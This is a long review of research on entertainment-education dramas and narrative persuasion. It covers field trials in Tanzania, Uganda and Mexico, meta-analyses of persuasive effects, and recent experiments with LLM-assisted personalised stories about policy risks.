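Viewers' friends who did not attend the screenings learned a few facts at most. The researchers also measured conformity, tradition and self-direction at the start and found no consistent link between these values and how strongly people responded. They did not test whether *Shuga* changed the values.

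### Forced marriage, two weeks and fifteen months later

Green, Groves and colleagues (2022), in *A Radio Drama's Effects on Attitudes Toward Early and Forced Marriage*, counted 79 randomized trials of entertainment-education since 2014, only five of which measured outcomes at least a year later. Their own trial, in 30 villages in the Tanga region of Tanzania, measured outcomes after 15 months.

The researchers invited about 1,200 adults to an evening in a classroom or meeting hall, and 83 per cent came. In half the villages, the audience heard *Tamapendo*, a locally written serial cut to just under two hours. Fatuma, a clever schoolgirl, learns that her father has promised her to a rich older man. She argues with the imam, citing Islamic teaching on a woman's right to consent, and in the last scene she refuses the marriage with the support of her mother and best friend. The other villages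 heard a drama about HIV.

Two weeks later, interviewers asked people whether they agreed that a girl should have no say in whom she marries and should leave the choice to her father. In the comparison villages 82 per cent disagreed, and *Tamapendo* raised this share by 9.7 percentage points. Green and colleagues describe the effect as more than half a standard deviation, but they use the standard deviation of village averages, which is much smaller than that of individual answers. Using the standard deviation of individual answers, as is usual, the effect is about 0.25 SD.

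After 15 months the effect was down to 2.6 points, but listeners seem to have kept their view while the comparison villages moved closer to it. Rejection in the comparison villages had risen from 82 per cent at the first interview to 90 per cent at the second. Adding the estimated effects gives about 92 and 93 per cent among *Tamapendo* listeners. It is unclear why opinion in the comparison villages changed. Tanzania's highest court had upheld a ban on marriage under 18 in the meantime, but fewer than 6 per cent of respondents had heard of it. With about nine in ten people already agreeing with the drama, a yes-or-no question also left little room to detect a difference. A question about how strongly people agreed or disagreed still showed a significant effect.

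The results for perceived norms were different. Without the drama, people thought their neighbours were more tolerant of forced marriage than they themselves were. Across a set of hypothetical cases, 15 per cent of the comparison group approved of the marriage, but 43 per cent thought others in the community would. *Tamapendo* narrowed this gap by about 5 or 6 percentage points, a borderline result, and the change had disappeared after 15 months. Listeners had also become more willing to report the marriage of a 13-year-old to the village leader, but this effect faded too.

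The drama had little effect beyond its own plot. It made people less accepting of an under-age marriage when the family needed money, as Fatuma's father did, but not when the parents were worried about a badly behaved daughter. Listeners became slightly more favourable to equality at school and at work. *Tamapendo* also shows Fatuma's father abusing her mother, but two weeks later the trial found no reduction in acceptance of wife-beating, and the estimates pointed slightly towards an increase.

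Listeners to *Tamapendo* also did not become more likely to back a candidate who promised to fight child marriage. Other dramas have had more effect on listeners' politics. The HIV drama that served as the placebo may have increased demand for local treatment, as Green, Groves and Manda (2021) report in *A Radio Drama's Effects on HIV Attitudes and Policy Priorities*. In *Radio Dramas Can Build Political Support for Environmental Protection*, Rahmani, Emmanuel and colleagues (2024) tested a story about villagers who campaign against a corrupt deal between developers and an official. They played it or a placebo to 1,360 people in 34 Tanzanian villages and found that the story increased political support for environmental protection. The plots may account for some of the difference, since in *Tamapendo* the village leaders don't help Fatuma and she wins her case within her own circle.

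### Less violence without a change in attitudes

In Uganda, a drama apparently reduced violence against women without making viewers see it as less acceptable. In a 2015 pilot, the researchers had shown videos that portrayed such violence as illegal and wrong, but two months later they found no change in viewers' attitudes. For the main trial, they therefore also encouraged people to report violence.

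Green, Wilke and Cooper (2020), in *Countering Violence Against Women by Encouraging Disclosure*, describe 670 film screenings in 112 villages, attended by more than 10,000 adults. *Silence Begets Violence* (Green, Wilke and Cooper, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, describes the treatment as three short videos. People in the comparison villages saw placebo material. Interviewers visited two and eight months later to conduct what appeared to be an unrelated survey. The sample was 5,534 people, according to J-PAL's *A Mass Media Intervention to Reduce Violence Against Women in Rural Uganda*.

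The videos again had no significant effect on whether people thought a husband may ever hit his wife. In the comparison villages, almost two-thirds of women expected their neighbours to punish them socially for reporting violence, and the videos cut that belief by 18 per cent. Women became more willing to report violence to their families and the village authorities, and both men and women became more confident that neighbours would step in. Over six months, the chance that women in a household suffered violence fell by five percentage points.

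That last figure depends on what people told an interviewer. The real fall would be larger than five points if the videos made women more willing to disclose violence, because the survey would then have recorded a larger share of it in the treated villages, and smaller if they made some families more anxious to hide it. Green and colleagues argue that most villagers already disapproved of severe beatings, so the videos could reduce violence without changing that attitude, as long as husbands thought their wives or neighbours might tell someone.

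More recent work has tested much shorter exposure to dramas. In *The effect of radio dramas on willingness to report intimate partner violence* (2025), SantaMaria, Ringo and colleagues studied 1,009 people in 15 Tanzanian villages, who heard either a 90-second drama or nothing. This comparison is weaker than one with a placebo drama, because hearing any drama might affect how people answer.

### Does it matter who else is listening?

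The Ugandan result suggests that a drama works by changing what people expect of their neighbours. Researchers in the Nigerian trial looked for such a social effect but concluded that the drama had mainly influenced people individually. The experiment that most directly conflicts with their conclusion took place in 2013 in San Bartolomé Quialana, a Mexican village of about 2,500 people.

Arias (2018), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, argues that drama works by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone has heard a message and knows that everyone else has heard it too. A woman may privately think that wife-beating is wrong but believe that her neighbours accept it. If she hears a recording alone, she learns nothing about them. If she hears it from a loudspeaker on the town hall, she knows that they heard it as well, and objecting becomes safer.

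The loudspeaker in Quialana could be heard clearly in only part of the village because the ground was steep. Working with UNESCO, Arias used it to broadcast a 57-minute soap opera about a loving husband who turns violent. He invited some randomly chosen households within range to listen together in a cafeteria. He also gave some households out of range the same programme on a CD and let them think that few others had it. Interviewers visited within days, and Arias combined the answers into an index of opposition to violence and support for equality.

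| Group | Part of the village | People interviewed | Difference from the no-drama group (SD) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited to the meeting | Within range | 96 | +0.35 | 0.15 |
| Loudspeaker only | Within range | 82 | +0.19 | 0.14 |
| Private CD | Out of range | 59 | −0.12 | 0.18 |
| No drama | Out of range | 103 | – | – |

People invited to the meeting were 20 percentage points more likely than the CD group both to sign a petition for a support group and to say they would intervene if a neighbour beat his wife. They were also more pessimistic about whether the next generation of men would be less violent. Arias concluded that the drama influenced people through the social channel and that private persuasion had no effect.

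His data are too imprecise to support the second half of that conclusion. With a standard error of 0.18, the 95% confidence interval for the CD's effect is about −0.47 to +0.23 SD. *MTV Shuga* changed knowledge and attitudes in Nigeria by 0.10 to 0.13 SD, and his study could easily have missed a private effect of that size among 59 people in Quialana.

The first half has a different problem: Arias randomized only within each part of the village, so comparing public with private listening also means comparing two neighbourhoods. He found the neighbourhoods similar in housing records, and the result held among households close to the town hall, but housing records do not measure attitudes to violence. The randomized comparison, between the meeting and the loudspeaker alone, found no significant difference on the index. Only about one in four invited households sent anyone to the cafeteria.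 Arias can reply that people learned from the invitation that others would be listening, which is all his theory requires.

The Nigerian trial is far larger, but it did not test private viewing. Everyone who saw *Shuga* saw it in a hall with other young people from the area. The clips and the friends' tickets added more social information to an event that was already public, and the trial found that this made no difference. Banerjee and colleagues anticipated this objection. They found that the basic screening had shifted some perceptions of what the community thought, but that these shifts did not account for the changes in viewers' own attitudes. This evidence is useful, but it can't replace a comparison with people watching at home, because it depends on a model of how people combine new information with what they already believe, and on answers to questions such as how many of 20 neighbours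 would reveal that they had HIV.

The two trials' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. Subject matter probably explains part of the remaining difference. Banerjee and colleagues point out that sexual behaviour and HIV are very private, so viewers may not care about norms. Arias suggests that private persuasion might work better on less sensitive subjects, but HIV is hardly less sensitive than domestic violence, so sensitivity does not explain the difference. A better explanation may be that the behaviours differ in how much they depend on other people's reactions. Anyone with a voucher can take an HIV test without telling anyone, but a woman who reports a beating needs someone to believe her, and a neighbour who intervenes would like to know that others will approve. The Ugandan results fit this explanation well.

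*Father of the bride or steel magnolias* (2022) reports similar evidence from a trial in Pakistan, which compared entertainment-education about child marriage for men and boys, for women and girls, and for both. Child marriage of girls fell when the programme reached men, with or without women. But men gave weight to the social consequences of a marriage only when women had also taken part.

The Tanzanian marriage trial fits less well. Weddings are very public, yet listeners' own attitudes changed more than their perceptions of their neighbours, and the change lasted longer. But giving an interviewer an opinion is easier than acting on it, and willingness to report a marriage, the answer closest to an action, faded along with the perceived norm. The timing of the interviews may matter for the same reason. Arias measured perceptions within days, when everyone in Quialana knew that the village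 had just heard its first soap opera, whereas the Nigerian team waited eight months.

So far, there is good evidence that a drama can inform people and change what they do without added peer pressure, and weaker evidence that a shared broadcast helps when the behaviour needs other people's support. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign private or public listening to the same drama across dozens of villages, then track both a behaviour that people can carry out alone and one that needs others' support.

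## How stories persuade, and what the pooled experiments show

A trial that compares listeners with non-listeners can show that a drama changed people, but it seldom shows how. Researchers have proposed five main explanations. In all of them, the listener ends up agreeing with the story, so telling them apart means looking at the steps before that and the conditions under which each should fail.

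### Five explanations

Suppose that a woman who wants a large family listens to the Sudanese drama about Awatif, the mother of six who changes her mind.

**Transportation.** A listener may become absorbed in the story, a state researchers call transportation and measure by questionnaire. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, describe it as attention, mental images and feelings all focused on the story's events. While she is absorbed, facts that contradict the story come to mind less easily. She is less inclined to dispute it, its events feel more like her own experience, and she cares more about the characters and so about what they think. On this account, the more absorbed she is, the more the story should persuade her.

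Green and Brock tested this on readers. They measured absorption with 15 items, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", each rated on a seven-point scale. In the first three experiments, people read a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers agreed more with the beliefs the story implied and found fewer false notes in it. This is only a correlation, and people who already agree with a story may become absorbed in it more easily. Green and Brock therefore ran a fourth experiment, with 258 people and a different story, in which they used reading instructions to make some readers less absorbed. Those readers also agreed with the story less. This is better evidence, although the instructions may also have stopped people taking the story in. Labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made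 no difference.

In a later review, *Narrative Transportation* (2024), Green and Appel no longer assume that absorbed readers leave the real world behind. Readers pay more attention at suspenseful moments and less between them, and in one study the more absorbed people also thought more about themselves and the real world. Stories often bring back personal memories, which strengthen the message when they fit it. A memory of a dangerous birth would strengthen the message of Awatif's story, while a happy memory of a crowded house might interrupt the reader's absorption.

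**Identification.** Cohen and Tal-Or, in *Antecedents of identification*, define identification as adopting a character's emotions, perspective and goals. Whose side a story is told from should therefore matter a great deal. If the writers presented the same events through Awatif's husband Hassan, a listener who identified with him should end up closer to his views, however absorbed she was in the story. *Empowering Stories*, an experimental study of stories with strong protagonists, found that identification and transportation are closely related but separate. It suggests that identification probably matters more when a character voices the message, and transportation when the message is the moral of the whole story.

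**Less counter-arguing.** According to the elaboration likelihood model, a standard theory of persuasion, people who are motivated to think about a message weigh its arguments and rebut the weak ones. *Entertainment-Education and Elaboration Likelihood* (Slater and Rouner, 2002) extended the model to stories. If a health worker tells a woman to have fewer children, she may reply that children are a blessing. When a drama makes the same point, nobody is talking to her, so she has no reason to prepare a reply. The communication researcher Emily Moyer-Gusé extended the argument to characters. According to Oschatz and Marker's summary in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (2020), she argues that people resist when they feel pushed to change, but that feeling connected to a character makes them more trusting. If this is how stories work, their advantage over plain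 arguments should be largest among people who disagree at the outset.

**Rewarded models.** Bandura's theory, on which Sabido built his method, requires the listener to see what happens to the characters as a result of their choices, but she doesn't have to be absorbed in the story. Self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can do something, is also central to the theory. When Awatif stands up to her husband and it turns out well, the listener should become more confident that she could do the same. The Brazilian finding that births fell more after a novela whose heroine rose in status fits this account.

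**Parasocial bonds.** A parasocial relationship is a bond that an audience member feels with a media figure or character who does not know them. After some months, the listener may think of Bahia, the midwife, as a friend and take her advice as a friend's. Such a bond takes time to form, so a long serial should persuade much better than a single episode.

These explanations overlap, and so do the questionnaires. Green and Appel report correlations of 0.73 to 0.86 between the transportation scale and a rival scale of "narrative engagement", so the two measure nearly the same thing. A review they cite compared 23 questionnaires on absorption and related states, with 484 items in total.

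### Three pooled analyses

A pooled analysis, or meta-analysis, combines the results of many studies into an average that gives precise studies more weight. The usual weight is one divided by the square of the standard error. Suppose one study finds an effect of 0.5 SD with a standard error of 0.2, and another finds 0.1 SD with a standard error of 0.1. Their weights are 25 and 100, so the average is

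(25 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.1) / 125 = 0.18 SD,

much closer to the second study than to the first.

The largest such analysis of drama, by Rahmani and colleagues, covers 24,380 people in 12 countries. Of its 77 comparisons, 63 tested a radio, television or film story against an unrelated placebo or nothing. The average effect across all outcomes was 0.236 SD (95% confidence interval 0.139 to 0.332).

Two narrower reviews allow a comparison. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of Entertainment-Education interventions* (Doré, Rebitschek and colleagues, 2025) pooled 39 controlled studies on health. *The effectiveness of using entertainment education narratives to promote safer sexual behaviors* (Orozco-Olvera, Shen and Cluver, 2019) pooled ten studies of young people, and included only those that measured outcomes at least a week after exposure. The table gives each average effect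 in SD, with its 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Outcome | Rahmani and colleagues: all subjects | Doré and colleagues: health | Orozco-Olvera and colleagues: sexual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or beliefs | 0.316 (0.082 to 0.550) | 0.48 (0.23 to 0.74) | 0.67 (0.32 to 1.02) |
| Attitudes | 0.276 (0.149 to 0.404) | 0.18 (0.05 to 0.30) | No clear effect |
| Intentions | 0.299 (0.114 to 0.484) | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.26) | – |
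| Behaviour | 0.21 (0.008 to 0.411) | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) | 0.09 (0.06 to 0.12) |
| Priority given to the issue | 0.163 (−0.129 to 0.455) | – | – |
| Perceived norms | 0.058 (−0.185 to 0.301) | – | – |

In all three reviews, dramas increased people's knowledge and had a small effect on their behavior. But the reviews are not independent, because the *MTV Shuga* trial is in both the first and the third, and Orozco-Olvera worked on both that trial and one of the reviews. The third also includes the evaluations of *Twende na Wakati* and *16 and Pregnant*, neither of which was randomized.

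The third review's null result for attitudes is less of a conflict than it looks, because it rests on four studies that measured intentions to take precautions. Only one of them, the *Shuga* trial, also asked about attitudes in the usual sense. The effect was slightly negative in studies that asked within a month and slightly positive (0.08 SD) in those that asked later. Orozco-Olvera and colleagues suspect that the early answers reflect how people report their intentions rather than a real backlash.

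The health figures are less certain than the table suggests. Doré and colleagues' estimate for knowledge leaves out one study as an outlier, and including it lowers the estimate to 0.20 SD, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.74. According to Rahmani and colleagues' appendix, that study showed 627 people online either clips from *Contagion*, a film about a pandemic, or a plain informational message about influenza. The plain message would be expected to teach more facts about influenza than the thriller. Removing the study gives Doré and colleagues a cleaner estimate of what a story does compared with very little, but it also excludes a large test of whether a story does better than information. The average effect on their combined index also varied with the comparison. It was 0.60 SD in studies whose control group got nothing or stayed on a waiting list, and 0.19 SD in studies whose control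 group got other material. They also found signs of publication bias, whereas Rahmani and colleagues found no tendency for small studies to report larger effects.

Only eight of the pooled studies measured perceived norms, which is too few to draw a conclusion. The interval for the effect on norms includes both zero and 0.276, the effect on attitudes, so the data do not show that norms change less than attitudes do. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that norms "remain largely unchanged", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. Their results count against the confident claim that dramas change attitudes mainly by changing norms, but they are compatible with the effect that Paluck reported from Rwanda.

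### Smaller effects outside the laboratory

The average effect in Rahmani and colleagues' analysis was 0.322 SD in laboratory experiments and 0.112 SD in field experiments. The interval for the field experiments, −0.080 to 0.303, includes zero, so the field result alone does not establish that dramas have any effect there. In the earlier example of rating a two-child family from 0 to 10, with an SD of 2, these effects would raise the average rating by about 0.64 points in the laboratory and 0.22 points in the field.

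Some of the gap may come from the settings. Students in a laboratory have little to do but watch, and they usually fill in the questionnaire right afterwards. Rahmani and colleagues cite research in which the same message had stronger effects in a laboratory-like setting than in the field. But field experiments also tend to cover different topics and measure effects later, and the pooled comparison cannot separate these influences.

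Doré and colleagues point out that an earlier review of health dramas found the opposite, with larger effects in field studies than in experiments. They suggest that people may be more easily absorbed in a story in their ordinary surroundings, where nobody is observing them. A simpler explanation is that most of the studies in the earlier review were observational. People who choose to follow a health drama may already care more about their health, and in an observational study that difference can look like an effect of the drama. The randomized field experiments are better evidence of what a broadcast does, even though their average effect is uncertain.

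The mix of studies may also help explain why older estimates were higher. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, found a correlation of 0.19 between exposure to a story and attitudes consistent with it, equivalent to about 0.39 SD. Most of the experiments in Africa and Asia came later.

### How long the effect lasts

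Studies that measured outcomes immediately found an average effect of 0.268 SD, and those that waited more than a day found 0.199 SD. Rahmani and colleagues report that the difference is not statistically significant, and the delayed effect is clearly above zero. Because the two averages come from different studies, they can't show how much the effects fade. To measure that, researchers have to question the same people twice. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that almost all the studies that did so found a decline, though some effects were still detectable after more than a year. More than half of the studies measured outcomes only once, straight after the story.

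Knowledge seems to fade fastest. In the studies of sexual behaviour that Orozco-Olvera and colleagues pooled, the effect on knowledge was 1.14 SD in tests within a month and 0.15 SD in later tests. The early and late results again come from different studies, but the gap is so large that differences in design are unlikely to explain all of it. Effects on behaviour did not decline significantly with time, although eight studies could have revealed only a steep decline.

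### Dramas with and without a message

Rahmani and colleagues found almost the same average effect for dramas written to persuade (0.233 SD) as for ordinary entertainment (0.241 SD). The ordinary entertainment included an *X-Files* episode about a conspiracy, *The Hunger Games*, and films with many or few drinking scenes, which Dutch researchers showed to male students in a room arranged like a bar. If both kinds are equally persuasive, writers can change an audience's opinions without meaning to, as TV Globo's writers may have done.

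The comparison is unfair, though, because researchers mostly tested the purpose-built dramas in the field, where effects are smaller, and the ordinary entertainment in the laboratory. They also chose films that seemed likely to affect a particular opinion, so the average does not represent the effect of a typical evening's television.

The way Rahmani and colleagues coded the results may have raised the figure for entertainment further. When a study did not make clear which way a story should move opinion, they recorded the size of the effect and ignored its direction. This makes chance differences look like effects. If a film had no influence and the study's standard error was 0.2, the recorded effect would still average about 0.16 SD. The size of this bias depends on how many findings they coded this way, but it would probably affect ordinary films most, since their makers had no stated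 aim to compare the results with.

Individual films and episodes can fail to change viewers' beliefs. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* (2018) reports two experiments, in Belgium and the United Kingdom, in which an *X-Files* episode did not persuade viewers to believe in conspiracies.

### Is a story better than a plain argument?

The theories of transportation and counter-arguing imply that a story should persuade better than a lecture with the same content. In the 14 comparisons that tested this, Rahmani and colleagues found an average advantage for stories of 0.231 SD, with an interval from −0.133 to 0.595. The data are consistent with a large advantage, no advantage or a small disadvantage. The central estimate is also not very believable, because it is nearly as large as the effect of a story compared with no relevant message (0.236 SD), which would mean that the lecture had almost no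 effect.

Oschatz and Marker obtained a more precise answer from 14 studies, nearly all on health, that each compared a single print, audio or video story with a non-narrative message. The story's advantage was 0.14 SD immediately (interval 0.048 to 0.239) and 0.16 SD later (0.062 to 0.261). They conclude that the advantage persists, but their own regression casts some doubt on this, because the advantage shrank by 0.002 SD for each extra day of delay. They describe that as close to zero, but over 60 days it adds up to 0.12 SD, most of the advantage.

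A story's advantage depends heavily on what it is compared with. Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues (2015), in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude*, pooled studies that compared stories with statistics. Statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, but stories had more influence on intentions. Across the three analyses, stories seem to have at most a modest advantage over other messages, and that advantage may not extend to teaching facts.

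That advantage applies only once people are watching. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that a story's main strength may be that it attracts a large and varied audience, including people who would avoid a lecture. Suppose that a drama and a lecture each change their viewers' attitudes by 0.1 SD, but 50 per cent of a town watches the drama and 5 per cent watches the lecture. The average change across the town is 0.05 SD from the drama and 0.005 SD from the lecture. An experiment in which every participant watched one or the other would miss this tenfold difference.

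This idea has some indirect support. In one cited study, participants found a narrative film about detecting cervical cancer more interesting and enjoyable than a didactic film on the same subject. But enjoying an assigned film is different from choosing it over other programmes. None of the pooled experiments that compared stories with other messages let people decide whether to watch, so the idea remains untested.

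### How the five explanations fare

Researchers have tested transportation, or absorption in a story, more often than any other explanation, but the pooled results support it only weakly. Six of the studies that Oschatz and Marker analysed measured it. Stories absorbed people somewhat more than other messages did (a standardized effect of 0.21), and absorbed people were slightly more persuaded (0.05). Multiplying the two gives the part of stories' persuasive advantage that came through absorption, about 0.01, compared with 0.13 that did not. Absorption made no detectable contribution at the later measurement.

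The result does not refute the theory, because the analysis had little statistical power and a questionnaire filled in afterwards measures transportation imperfectly, which would make its contribution look smaller than it is. Still, if transportation were the main reason stories persuade, we would expect it to account for more than a fourteenth of their advantage.

The evidence on counter-arguing is also mixed. In *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, Ratcliff and Sun (2020) describe growing support for the idea that stories reduce resistance, but they found only nine experiments that directly compared stories with other messages on this point. A modest overall advantage for stories is compatible with the theory, but the pattern across health topics fits it less well. Doré and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 SD for dramas about prevention and −0.01 SD for those about giving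 up a harmful habit. People who smoke have more reason to argue back than people who are being encouraged to eat well, so stories should be especially useful with them. These figures do not test that prediction directly, because they combine comparisons with no message and comparisons with other messages. A lecture might have been even less effective than a drama at getting people to give up a habit.

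Bandura's account has the clearest support. Ten of the health studies measured self-efficacy and found an average increase of 0.40 SD, as we would expect if viewers learn from characters that they can do something themselves. But a drama that explains where to get a test, or how to ask for one, could raise confidence simply by giving information. To isolate the effect of the character's example, an experiment would have to keep the information the same and change whether the character succeeds.

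The pooled experiments hardly test parasocial bonds. Oschatz and Marker included only single exposures, and most of the controlled viewings in Orozco-Olvera and colleagues' review lasted less than an hour. The older review of health dramas found larger effects from repeated exposure, but in observational studies the people who watch many episodes are often those who liked the first. The evidence on identification is less limited, but too few of the studies measured it in the same way for Oschatz and Marker to pool the results.

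### Attitudes to an issue, and values

In a footnote to their finding on behaviour, Rahmani and colleagues write that experiments offer "few examples of narratives that produce broad changes in audiences' value orientations". Attitudes tend to change only on the issues that a story discusses or portrays.

One of the experiments they include illustrates the distinction. Researchers randomly assigned 193 people to watch episodes of either *Little Mosque on the Prairie*, a sitcom about Muslims in a small Canadian town, or *Friends*. If people who watched *Little Mosque* became less prejudiced against Muslims, that would be a change in their attitude to the group portrayed. A change in their values would also have affected, for instance, how much weight they gave to tradition or to the welfare of strangers in general.

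The *Tamapendo* trial in Tanzania is consistent with the footnote, since listeners became less accepting of an under-age marriage only when the reason for it resembled the one in the story. If the drama had made people value girls' freedom more in general, the reason for the marriage should not have mattered.

The footnote describes the literature and is not an estimate, because Rahmani and colleagues did not pool values as an outcome. The appendix lists the subject of each experiment, and political values appear for three studies, all by the same two researchers and all using dystopian films such as *The Hunger Games*. Because so few researchers have looked for a change in values, the scarcity of examples is only modest evidence that stories do not cause one, though it is much stronger evidence that nobody has shown they do.

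The sample also limits the conclusion. Rahmani and colleagues published their analysis in October 2025, but their search for studies ended in 2020, so the analysis leaves out *Tamapendo* and other recent trials. Of the 57 papers, 42 report research in the United States. Perhaps most importantly, the experiments are short. The values that guide a person's choices develop over many years, and it would be surprising if an hour of television changed them. Comparing an hour of drama with an hour of something else cannot show the effects of years of stories. The Brazilian birth records cover years but contain no information about values.

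The five explanations also give little reason to expect a broad change from a single plot. A listener copies the behaviour she has seen rewarded, or stops disputing the story's claims, and both effects concern what is in the story. A parasocial bond could have a wider influence, because people listen to their friends on many subjects, but of the five it requires the longest exposure, and these experiments have tested it least.

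## Experiments with stories an AI writes for one person

In the experiments described so far, everyone who got the drama heard or saw the same one. An LLM can instead write a story about the person who will read it, including her job, commute and children. The most thorough tests of such stories come from the University of Michigan. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked people to write, with an AI system's help, about their own lives after a policy had gone wrong.

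### How the As-If Machine works

The participant first fills in a form about her circumstances, and the software turns her answers into a short profile. Suppose she drives a bus and has a bad knee. Four "agents", each an LLM with its own instructions, then share the work. The Initializer writes an opening event that fits her life, in which she asks for a specialist appointment and learns that the wait is 14 months. The Predictor lists the consequences of that delay for someone in her position, such as lost shifts. The Storyteller combines the opening and the consequences into a plot of about 100 words.

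She sees only the opening and continues the story herself. When she pauses mid-sentence, the Autocompleter suggests the next few words, which she can accept by pressing a key or ignore by typing on. The suggestions draw on her profile, the hidden plot and everything she has written so far, so the plot can influence a story she experiences as her own. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a similar effect of opinionated writing assistants, whose users come up with fewer ideas from memory and spend more effort judging the assistant's suggestions.

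Early testers disliked suggestions that told them what they felt, so Ashkinaze and colleagues instructed the Autocompleter to leave emotions to the writer. It made 23,496 suggestions across the two studies, and participants accepted about one in six. The accepted text mostly described objects and settings, and participants wrote about the worry and panic themselves. The system never argued for a policy. Its agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive model.

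### Two risks, two comparison groups

The study of science funding had 1,007 participants. The first group of 333 spent about six minutes working with the As-If Machine on a story in which cuts to grants for training specialists had lengthened the wait for an appointment. Another 331 read a ready-made story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new immunotherapy. The other 343 used the As-If Machine to write about meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

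The study of satellite cybersecurity had 894 participants. Of these, 298 wrote for seven minutes about a day when a cyberattack on satellites disrupted their lives, 303 read a scenario from a NATO workshop, and 293 wrote about the same unrelated subjects as before.

Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about policy and about psychological closeness, which is how close a risk feels to a person's own life. The table shows the effect of the As-If Machine in standard deviations (SD), with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. "Unfamiliar" participants had rated their knowledge of the issue at 1 or 2 out of 7 before they began.

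| Outcome and comparison | Everyone | Unfamiliar | More familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Science funding** | | | |
| Closeness, against the expert story | 0.36 (0.22 to 0.49) | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.94) | 1.09 | 0.52 |
| Attitudes, against the expert story | 0.16 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.24) | 0.21 | −0.01 |
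| **Satellite cybersecurity** | | | |
| Closeness, against the expert story | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.05) | 1.22 | 0.62 |
| Attitudes, against the expert story | 0.54 (0.39 to 0.69) | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.82) | 0.84 | 0.53 |

The effect on closeness was almost the same in both studies. But one question asked people whether they could clearly imagine how cuts to science funding might affect them personally, and the As-If group had just spent six minutes imagining that. The result therefore partly reflects their having done the task.

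The effect on attitudes is more informative. It was large for satellites but small for science funding, where the difference from unrelated writing was not statistically significant. The As-If Machine also outperformed both expert stories, but neither of those had a statistically detectable effect. People who read about the girl with cancer ended up 0.06 SD less supportive of science funding than people who had written about celebrities and colours, and the NATO scenario raised support for satellite security by only 0.12 SD.

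### Why some people moved more than others

In the science study, all of the change in attitudes came from people who knew little about the issue. The story can teach something to a person who has never thought about how research grants affect her own doctor, but people who follow the subject have probably already made the connection. The feedback on satellites supports this explanation. In about a third of the substantive comments on what had worked, people described discovering that they depended on satellites in a way they hadn't noticed, often for card payments.

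Familiarity mattered less in the satellite study, where even the better-informed participants shifted their views by about half a standard deviation. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people's opinions on satellite security were already less settled than their opinions on science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over the previous two years. Political ideology explained 3.9 per cent of the variation in attitudes to science funding, but only 0.7 per cent for satellite security.

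That explanation is plausible, but the studies did not test it directly, and they measured attitudes differently. The science study used only two questions. One asked how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade, which a story about a future wait for a doctor would probably not change. The other asked what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health, and the answers varied so widely (an SD of more than 20 percentage points) that a modest shift would have been hard to detect. The satellite study used seven questions, including whether people would vote against a candidate who cut the funding. The different questions may therefore explain some of the gap between 0.16 and 0.54 SD.

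### Personal relevance and absorption

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether the As-If Machine worked by drawing people into the story, as it should have if absorption is what makes a story persuasive. They used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the parts that appear to pass through different intermediate steps. They pooled the two studies and compared the As-If group with the readers of the expert stories. The route through closeness alone accounted for 0.15 SD of the effect on attitudes, the route through closeness and then absorption accounted for another 0.05 SD, and the route through absorption alone accounted for none.

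The model assumes that closeness comes before absorption. If we treat them as separate routes instead, the 0.05 is attributable to absorption and 0.15 still to closeness, so closeness ranks higher either way. This ranking is also consistent with the pooled experiments on ordinary stories, in which absorption explained very little of the persuasive advantage.

None of this shows that closeness caused the change in attitudes. The researchers assigned people to tasks at random, but they could not assign them a level of closeness, and they measured closeness and attitudes in the same sitting. People who already support science may find it more relevant to their lives for that reason. The analysis also probably overstates the effect of closeness. In the science study's comparison with unrelated writing, the total effect on attitudes was 0.10 SD, but the analysis attributed 0.33 SD to closeness,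 which leaves −0.23 SD for everything else. Taken literally, these figures would mean that the story would have turned people against science funding if it had not also made the issue feel close.

Personal relevance distracted some participants. In the science study, about 13 per cent of the substantive complaints came from people who had concentrated on their own predicament rather than the policy. Others found a 14-month wait implausible, and one called the satellite attack "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Two people in the satellite study received suggestions that did not fit the facts of their lives, including a phone call to an aunt who had died.

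### Was it the personal details?

The As-If Machine combines personal details, an AI-written opening, suggestions and the act of writing, and the experiments did not test these separately. Writing may produce much of the effect without any AI. *The effect of narratives on perceived antibacterial resistance susceptibility*, a paper on Dutch medical students, cites an earlier experiment in which some people wrote a scenario about how they had caught chlamydia and others read a ready-made one. The writers found the scenario easier to imagine and felt more at risk. In the Michigan studies, the amount of AI text that people accepted had no relation to how much closer the issue felt or to their attitudes. This is weak evidence because participants chose how much to accept, but it is consistent with the idea that their own writing mattered most. A group that wrote about the 14-month wait without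 any help would have shown whether writing alone was enough.

*When a Story Feels Like Mine* (Quan, Olalere and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study in which participants read stories but did not write any. It had 31 people aged 61 to 82 read four short first-person stories about health habits, all written by an LLM. Two were the same for everyone. The system based the other two on each reader's answers about what they wanted to change and what stood in their way. It first inferred what kind of support the reader needed, such as help starting a habit or returning to one after a lapse. It then chose a strategy, usually from a list of 36, and wrote a story in which that strategy was the turning point. For example, a reader who struggled to keep up their walks might get a story whose narrator never lets herself miss two days in a row.

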